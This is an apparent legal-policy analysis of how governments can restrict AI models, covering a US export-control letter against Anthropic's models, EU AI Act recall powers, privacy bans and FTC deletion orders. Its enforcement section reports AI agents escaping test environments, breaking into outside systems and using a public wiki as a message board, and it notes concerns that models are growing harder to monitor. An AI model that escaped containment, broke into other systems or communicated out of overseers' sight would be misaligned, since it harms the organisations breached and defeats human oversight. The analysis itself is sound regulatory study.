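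The definition of a military-intelligence "use" is harder for the government to meet. It covers work on weapons and other military equipment, such as developing, operating or repairing them, in support of a military intelligence agency. Breaking into a foreign ministry's email would not obviously qualify. The government would have a stronger argument that the models risked reaching a military-intelligence *user*, because BIS defined users by the organisation they belong to, not by what they do with the product.

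Section 744.22 also made applying for a licence nearly useless. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user involved. These rules suit a customer suspected of being a front for the GRU, but a Dutch bank that wanted Fable 5 to check its own code would have had no such information to give. Anthropic's realistic option was to get BIS to change the letter, and the episode ended when BIS did so.

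The other provision is a statute on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. § 4817. Under it, the president leads a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). The process must include a period for public notice and comment (FindLaw). The commerce secretary then sets controls on the technology identified through this process. These can include interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (Legalfix).

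This is the letter's strongest procedural support, because Congress expressly approved the use of "is informed" letters for emerging technology. But the power covers technology that the agencies have already identified, and the government has not shown that they identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or any class of similar models before 12 June. "Interim" could mean that a letter may go out while the agencies are still deliberating, though that reading fits poorly with a sentence about technology already "identified".

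### The model as an item

Neither provision helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting something. Export law deals in items, so someone has to say what the item is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled the export of model weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the BIS abstract, the rule placed a new control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced dual-use models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Several accounts say it rescinded the rule then, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

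Lutnick's letter named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model" and not their weights. Mayer Brown thinks this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself as controlled technology. To count as technology, information has to be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. (The regulatory definition of technology does contain the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.)

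This may not matter much for § 744.22, since BIS can apply it to any item subject to the regulations, listed or not. A file of weights on an American server is surely software or technology of some sort, so the government could probably satisfy this step by treating "the model" as the weights. That creates a problem at the next step, because the weights of Fable 5 never left the servers.

Anthropic might have been able to rely on § 734.7, an exception for published material. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument plausible, describing the provision as an exception for widely disseminated software and linking it to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The argument seems weaker than the article suggests if the item is the weights, which Anthropic kept secret, but stronger if it is access to the model, which Anthropic had offered worldwide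 three days earlier. The choice of item also creates a difficulty for the government, which needs it to be the weights to show that it is controlling a recognisable thing, but access to show that anything reached a foreigner.

### Use over the internet

Long before today's chatbots, BIS issued three advisory opinions on the remote use of computers and software. Advisory opinions are written answers about how the rules apply to a particular business. Latham & Watkins summarise the three. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer exports data produced with that power. In 2011 it concluded that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network.

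The 2014 opinion is the closest to the Fable 5 case. It concerned customers who ran a program on the provider's servers without downloading it, and BIS found that this involved "no export of software". The online software industry relied on this understanding as it grew. Without it, American companies might have had to check whether each foreign customer's login counted as an export.

The opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June, and Mayer Brown regards the letter as a break with them. But each opinion addresses a single set of facts, and none of them involved a program that could write a working attack on someone else's computer. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's traditional view is that remote use is not an export as long as the user cannot download the software and does not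 otherwise receive code, a licence key or *controlled technology*. A word processor easily meets that condition, but a model that can explain how to exploit an unpatched flaw might not, depending on what it is asked.

### An answer as a release

When foreign users are inside the United States, nothing crosses a border, so the government can apply export controls only if their use involves a "deemed export". This requires a "release" of technology or source code.

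BIS narrowed the meaning of "release" in a 2016 rule. An item has to reveal the technology to the person, so briefly seeing the item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to Fable 5, whose users see its answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. On this reading, Commerce had no power to cut off foreign nationals in the United States, except employees who worked directly with the weights.

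The essay identifies a second obstacle in how BIS treats ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run and people mostly cannot read. BIS left object code out of the deemed-export rule. It does not treat handing over object code as a release of what is inside, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code, slowly and imperfectly. A conversation with a model reveals much less of its inner workings than a copy of the program would.

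The government's better argument is that the model's answers can count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the definition of technology is broad enough to include an answer that contains the information needed to develop or use a controlled product, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. Anthropic clearly releases an answer to the user who reads it, so it would not matter that the weights stayed where they were.

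The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Lutnick named the models rather than any category of answer, that he did not specify a controlled product the answers might help with, and that answers nobody has requested are only potential. These objections defeat the theory as a defence of the June letter, but a better-drafted order could still rely on it. BIS might list certain kinds of answer, such as working exploits for unpatched software, and require a licence before any foreign person receives one. A company could comply by filtering its model's answers, and would have to switch the model off only if its filters were poor.

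| What the government controls | Who loses something | Fit with existing export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who would have received a copy | good |
| Dangerous answers | foreign users who ask for controlled know-how | arguable, if BIS names the product that the know-how serves |
| All access | every foreign user, whatever the question | poor, given BIS's position on hosted software |

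A control on the weights would not have affected ordinary customers. Rozenshtein notes that it could still have backfired by locking out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards and, in the long run, by making it hard for American labs to hire from abroad. Lutnick chose the broadest of the three targets, all access, which also has the least support in the regulations.

### The case for reaching all access

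The broad order makes most sense as prevention. If a model's filters don't work, nobody can separate dangerous answers from harmless ones in advance, so the government can stop the dangerous ones only by stopping them all. Working filters would let it leave the harmless answers alone. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access depends on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient, which was the point in dispute.

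Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, gives the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export control has always covered intangible things, and an official who believes that a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities is being cautious in stopping the transfer first and settling the technical argument later. Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a government cannot "un-export" a capability once it has spread.

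This is a good reason to act quickly, but not to think that the export statute covers the situation. A fire officer who is right that a building is dangerous may still need legal authority to close it.

Distillation offers a more direct route to jurisdiction. It means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, so that the second model gains some of the first one's abilities. If enough answers can carry the capability abroad, access begins to look like a slow export of the model itself. Anthropic has frequently warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek distill Claude, so it is awkward for the company to dismiss this argument. Congress takes the problem seriously too. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October on a proposal for the federal standards agency, NIST, to help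 companies counter foreign distillation campaigns.

But distillation takes very many queries, and most users never attempt it. A rule that treated every prompt as an export because a few million together might amount to one would cover every commercial model. The comparison with object code also counts against such a rule, since BIS has not treated ordinary software as a release just because laborious reconstruction is possible. A limit on queries per customer would address distillation much more precisely than a ban.

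Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a model needs control. The incremental test is whether the model materially adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, and the capability test is only whether it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence, that weaker models could find the same flaws, succeeds on the incremental test but is irrelevant to the capability test. Section 744.22 requires an "unacceptable risk" but sets no baseline for comparison, so BIS can use either test.

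Hoefer expects officials to drift towards the capability test because it is easier to administer. An incremental test requires the government to know what every other model in the world can do, including Chinese models, and to keep that knowledge current. The worry is reasonable, because nearly every leading model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, and the capability test would let officials restrict any of those models by letter.

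### Sanctions law as an alternative

Another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), is better suited to services. It lets the president regulate a wide range of dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The Treasury's sanctions office uses it against Russia, and those sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. Under IEEPA, the government would not have to show that a prompt and an answer amount to an export.

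The Harvard Law Review essay nonetheless considers IEEPA a weaker legal basis than export control. The Berman Amendment stops the president from using the act to regulate "informational materials", which arguably include a model's written answers. The essay considers Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information technology, as a possible basis. But that order was designed for imports of risky foreign equipment and requires agencies to decide which countries or persons are adversaries, so it would fit badly with a ban on all foreigners. The sanctions office also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

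Treasury could more plausibly name particular countries or organisations and forbid American companies to provide them with AI services. That would keep out some of the people the June letter was supposedly about without treating ordinary foreign users as if they worked for a hostile intelligence service. It would take longer to prepare, and a challenger could still invoke the Berman Amendment.

### The Remote Access Security Act

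Congress had been working on remote use for nearly two years before the letter, though its concern was chips. Since 2022 BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in a data centre outside China. The House passed a bill to close this gap in September 2024, but the Senate let it lapse. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed the new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

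The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS control remote access as well as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Because the definition does not mention a border, it would apparently cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco who used a model on a server in Oregon, and BIS would not need to make the argument about deemed exports and release.

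Opponents of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both make this argument. An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt. But one sponsor, Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that foreigners could train AI models on American chips remotely and that BIS had "no authority to require a license". Although he was talking about chips, it is hard to see why BIS would have power over remote use of a model if it lacks power over remote use of a chip.

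The bill would not have fixed every problem with the June letter. It does not extend the list of countries in § 744.22 or excuse the agencies from first identifying an emerging technology. Latham & Watkins point out that BIS would also have to write regulations specifying which items it meant to control. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, including their effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval. As worded, that duty applies to regulations and might not cover a private letter to one company.

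McCormick introduced the Senate version, *S. 3519* (2025), with Republican Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. It went to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025, and the House bill followed in January. In June, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, which tracks the House bill, still listed 13 January as the date of the last action, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. If the Senate has not passed the bill by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again for the second time.

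### Questions from Congress

Six days after the shutdown, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. The letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in § 4817 and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. The members also requested the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and the technical tests behind it. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones still on the market, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. Several questions were practical, such as who decides when access comes back and by what criteria.

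Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered some of these questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off.

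That may well be right for § 744.22, which gives the power to BIS alone. But it does not answer the four members' question about § 4817, where Congress required several agencies to take part earlier, in identifying the technology. Commerce is limited to the listed countries if it relies only on § 744.22, and if it also relies on § 4817, it has to explain why the interagency process did not take place.

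Kessler also denied that Amazon's complaint had been decisive. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI, elsewhere in the department. His answer is a little uncomfortable for the government because, by Anthropic's account, CAISI later found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler did not describe what CAISI had found before the letter went out.

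Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel a developer to take part in the voluntary testing scheme under the June executive order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. The scheme is not very voluntary if a company that declines can expect a letter like the one Anthropic received. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, had already complained that the letter imposed the mandatory clearance that the executive order said it was not creating, with even less process than the voluntary scheme.

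Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules for releasing frontier models but told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### After the letter

The government eased the order in two steps but kept the theory behind it. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. The exemption covered their foreign employees and expressly included "deemed exports", and a separate exemption covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*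 points out that using this term assumes that giving a foreign colleague access to a model is like teaching that colleague a controlled technique.

Lutnick used the same vocabulary on 30 June. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, withdrew the controls because of the risks the models "now" presented and said that exports and deemed exports no longer needed a licence. He did not concede that they had never needed one. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order but dropped the case before any ruling, so no court has tested the theory. Hoefer warned in June that enforcement decisions of this kind accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody ever proposed. There has been only one such letter so far, but Kessler's answer to Bera shows that BIS already treats it as a precedent.

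Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more orderly approach by using its 0Y521 classification, a holding category for items it wants to control before they have a permanent place on the control list. BIS could publish technical thresholds there for models of concern, so that developers would know before a launch whether they needed a licence. It would still have to explain publicly why using a model over the internet is an export.

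The bureau's main step on remote access since then has been an interim rule on chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of combined chip power.

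BIS put the licence requirement on shipping the chip across a border and made it depend on who will use the chip remotely. It did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. So when BIS had time to write a regulation, it avoided the claim on which Lutnick's letter had depended. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without overturning it. Morrison Foerster caution that the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, so BIS has not fully adopted the more modest view.

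The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control list entry for model weights, which were the part of a model that fitted export law best. Morrison Foerster lists no replacement. If officials decide that another model is too dangerous for foreigners to use, they will probably have to write another letter.

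## Safety, privacy and consumer law as grounds for withdrawal

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets officials seek a model's removal from the market on safety grounds, without having to argue that using it is an export. Washington had no such statute in June 2026. The relevant rules cover general-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Makers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely across the EU.

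National authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive, share enforcement of the EU AI Act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). But *Article 88, EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive enforcement powers for general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. A national regulator can ask the Commission to act against a model but cannot use these powers itself.

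### From a question to a recall

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.

The Commission would normally start with a request for information, a much milder step than withdrawal. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces the rule that the Commission can demand the technical documents providers must already keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The AI Office can test the model if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. Before testing, it must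 consult a board of member states under the European Commission's *Article 92*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out procedural rules from July 2026, allows the testers access to the weights, the source code and the servers, and potentially to everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would reveal what the testers did.

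The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk during the dialogue about a measure, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The June dispute ended similarly when Lutnick lifted the export controls based on Anthropic's promises, but under the EU procedure the promises would become part of a formal decision.

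A company that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in revenue could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", daily charges used to pressure a company into complying, but only in a passage on how to calculate amounts, and it grants no separate power to impose them. The Commission cannot shut down a model itself, so the model keeps running if its provider would rather pay than comply.

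The European Commission treats these steps as an escalating sequence. It describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where talks are not sufficient. The wording of Article 93 is looser about the order. The Commission needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request measures to reduce a risk, but this condition does not apply to a recall, which is far more drastic. The Commission would still have to respect proportionality, a general principle of EU law, and a judge would want to know why a milder step would not have worked.

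### Notice, urgency and review

EU law gives a model provider facing a recall the same procedural rights as makers of toys and machinery. Springlex (2024) reproduces the recital that extends these rights to model providers. According to *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), the authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. In June, Anthropic complained that it had been given 90 minutes and no details.

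Under the July rules, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the provider has broken the Act. This power is the closest European equivalent to the June letter, and the Commission could use it almost as quickly.

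The power to order interim measures may be the easiest part of the system to attack in court. Articles 93 and 101 do not mention it. The Commission wrote it into its own procedural rules in July, under a mandate to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". A provider could argue that rules on how to exercise existing powers cannot create a new one. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it act against a model's presence on the market and that the July rules only set out how to do so in an emergency. But that answer is harder to defend because Article 93 lets the Commission request measures, while the July rules let it order them.

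The EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act, according to the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It can also raise or lower fines. A company that complied with a recall and then sued would first have to show that a "request" counts as a decision. It would probably succeed, because EU judges look at whether an act has binding effects, and this request is backed by a fine. Going to court does not automatically suspend the measure, so the model would probably remain withdrawn during the case unless the judges granted temporary relief.

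All these rights belong to the provider. A hospital or software company that depends on the model has no right to be heard before a recall, and none of these provisions requires a wind-down period.

### Recalling a model that nobody has taken home

The European Commission's *Article 3*, not Article 93, defines "recall" and "withdrawal", and only for AI *systems*. A system is a working product, such as a chat app or a tool that screens job applications, while a model is the component inside it that produces the answers. Recalling a system means any measure aimed at getting it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled after organisations have received it. Withdrawing a system means preventing one still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Legislators revised the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

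If the same definitions were applied to models, recalling a hosted model such as Fable 5 would mean disabling its use, as Anthropic did on 12 June, because customers have nothing to return. The meaning of withdrawal is less clear. It could mean closing the model to new customers while existing ones keep access. But the Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use, and the maker of a hosted model supplies it again with every answer. On that reading, a withdrawal would also cut off existing customers, making it the same as a recall.

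If the Commission asks a provider only to "withdraw" a model, a business that has built a product on it could keep a working product or lose it, depending on how the provider interprets the request. A provider facing a large fine would have strong reason to choose the stricter interpretation. The Commission can avoid this by specifying in each request whom the provider must cut off and when.

Recall and withdrawal remain distinct for an open-weight model, but the provider can carry out only a withdrawal, since it cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded. However, the definition of recall covers measures "aiming to achieve" that result, so a provider could perhaps comply by asking every known user to delete the files, though it is unclear whether any would.

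National authorities have a separate power to recall AI systems. For example, if a recruitment tool built on Claude broke the Act, the national authority could require the tool's maker to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. The underlying model would stay available to everyone else. Many of the duties on such tools do not apply until December 2027 or later.

### The first months of enforcement

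The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported the next day, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that the powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three outside organisations' systems during tests. At the end of August, the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from AI developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name the developers.

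*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients of the requests. It cites a report that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, which would seem to exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen later said the first requests went to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. Both accounts could be true if the batch covered safety and copyright separately.

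At the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, which had by then also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman, answered that providers should get their house in order and that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was describing Article 93 accurately and announced no plan to use it. Still, Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

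On 9 October, the European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission records that its scientific panel held a special meeting the same day on loss of control, whether humans can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself. The two companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

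The Commission asked the companies a further round of questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December, and that Bloomberg had reported that formal probes could open before the end of the month. Such a probe would be a step towards a fine, but the Commission does not need to open one before requesting a recall.

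Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its maker is still testing it. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development "before they are placed on the market", and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exempts testing. The exemption does not protect testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's category for such testing describes deliberate trials of a product for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in hardly fits. The exemption is much less useful to a company whose escaped model was already on sale in Europe.

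Even if the Commission won that argument, a recall would be a poor remedy for these incidents. It would stop customers in Europe from using the model, but the maker could still run it in a laboratory in California, from which agents can reach European computers over the internet just as easily. The measures the Commission has asked about, such as stronger isolation during tests, are better remedies.

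The AI Office is also limited by its capacity. In the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The office can call on outside experts and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission has so far used only the mildest of its powers, while several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to back the whole range, up to removal from the market.

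### Privacy orders in Italy and South Korea

European privacy regulators took AI services offline before the AI Act existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a national authority to ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot processes personal data whenever someone logs in and types, so the company can comply only by no longer serving the people the ban protects.

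On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, and did not check users' ages although its terms excluded children under 13. It also said ChatGPT gave false information about real people. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy the next day.

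In mid-April 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, published its conditions for lifting the ban on ChatGPT. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, offer a way to correct or delete false information, stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data, and ask users their age. It had until September to introduce a proper age check. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model. The service returned on 28 April, after four weeks, but the Garante continued its investigation. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis.

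DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fared worse because it would not cooperate. Its chatbot became hugely popular in January 2025, and on 28 January the Garante asked what personal data it collected, from where, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect and no end date. The Garante listed no conditions for lifting the ban, although DeepSeek would at least have had to accept that the GDPR applied. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly still use it.

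In February 2025, DeepSeek conceded that it had paid too little attention to South Korean privacy law. On the recommendation of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission, it suspended new downloads of its app there from 15 February. People who already had the app kept it, and the website still worked. In EU terms, this was a withdrawal, not a recall. The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, including the text of prompts, which went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It told DeepSeek to delete those prompts, find a lawful basis for transfers abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

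| Order | Ground | Duration | Condition of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | no legal basis for training data, poor information, no age check | four weeks | new notices, rights to object and correct, age checks |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | inadequate answers about data use, denial that EU law applied | no end date | none listed |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | transfers abroad without consent, inadequate privacy policy | just over ten weeks, new downloads only | delete transferred prompts, lawful transfers, Korean-language policy |

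These orders restricted DeepSeek's service under privacy law but did not cover the model's weights, which the company had published. An Italian business could still run the model on its own hardware. No data would then go to DeepSeek, so the Garante's complaint would not apply.

The Garante could act alone because neither company had an office in the EU at the time. When a company has its main European base in one member state, that country's regulator takes the lead, and regulators in other member states can normally impose only urgent measures lasting up to three months. OpenAI has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. To repeat the 2023 order, the Garante would now have to work with the Irish regulator or show that the case was urgent.

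### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also act against the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, advised in *Opinion 28/2024* that an authority might order a company to erase a model it had trained on unlawfully processed data if lesser measures were not enough. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already been ordering such deletions for years.

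The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and every model or algorithm it had developed with them. It had 90 days to do so and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete its images and the models derived from them and to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

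Deletion orders are meant to stop a company from keeping the profit from data it had no right to use. Deleting only the data would not achieve this, because the model has already learned from it. The model must therefore be deleted too, which is harsher than any suspension in the EU or Asia because the company cannot get the model back by improving its privacy notice.

All three were small, specialised systems, and their owners settled. No court has decided whether the FTC could impose the same remedy on an unwilling maker of a general-purpose model. Such a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and engineers cannot reliably remove the influence of one unlawful batch, so the order would mean destroying the model or retraining it. A judge might well find that disproportionate if the unlawful data were a tiny share of the total. Such an order is more realistic against a model that a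 company has adapted for one purpose with one set of customer records.

The FTC has also become less inclined to restrict AI products. In 2024 it barred the company Rytr from offering a tool that wrote customer reviews, because people could use it to produce fake ones. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, saying it unduly burdened innovation.

### American safety laws and voluntary promises

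California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, but none of these laws appears to let an official order a model's withdrawal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The governor had vetoed an earlier, much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down.

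New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the final law. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, follows the same general pattern and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

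SB 53 provides an indirect route to withdrawal because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company commits in its framework to withdrawing a model that passes a danger threshold, but keeps the model running, the attorney general could seek a fine. But the company writes the threshold and can leave it out. An attorney general could also sue under ordinary consumer protection law and ask a judge for an injunction, which would take longer and require proof of actual or likely harm to the public.

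The federal executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only voluntary testing before release and grants no power to remove a model afterwards. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. The deadlines announced so far concern oversight inside the companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

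If a company falsely tells the public that it follows the accord, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. But the FTC would be punishing the false statement, so the model could stay on sale.

### The powers compared

The powers differ most in how much warning a company gets and how easily it can have a judge review the government's decision. Export control provides the least warning and is the hardest to challenge in court. Congress exempted it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a company has to argue that the government violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority.

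| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | Notice | Appeal | Territorial reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department (BIS) | risk of military-intelligence use; emerging technology | none required | courts, on narrow grounds | foreign persons everywhere, including inside the US |
| EU request to restrict, withdraw or recall | European Commission | "necessary and appropriate" | at least 10 working days, unless urgent | EU Court of Justice | EU market |
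| EU interim measure | European Commission | urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act | possibly none | EU Court of Justice | EU market |
| GDPR ban on processing | national privacy authorities | breach of data protection law | possibly none | national courts | usually people in the authority's country |
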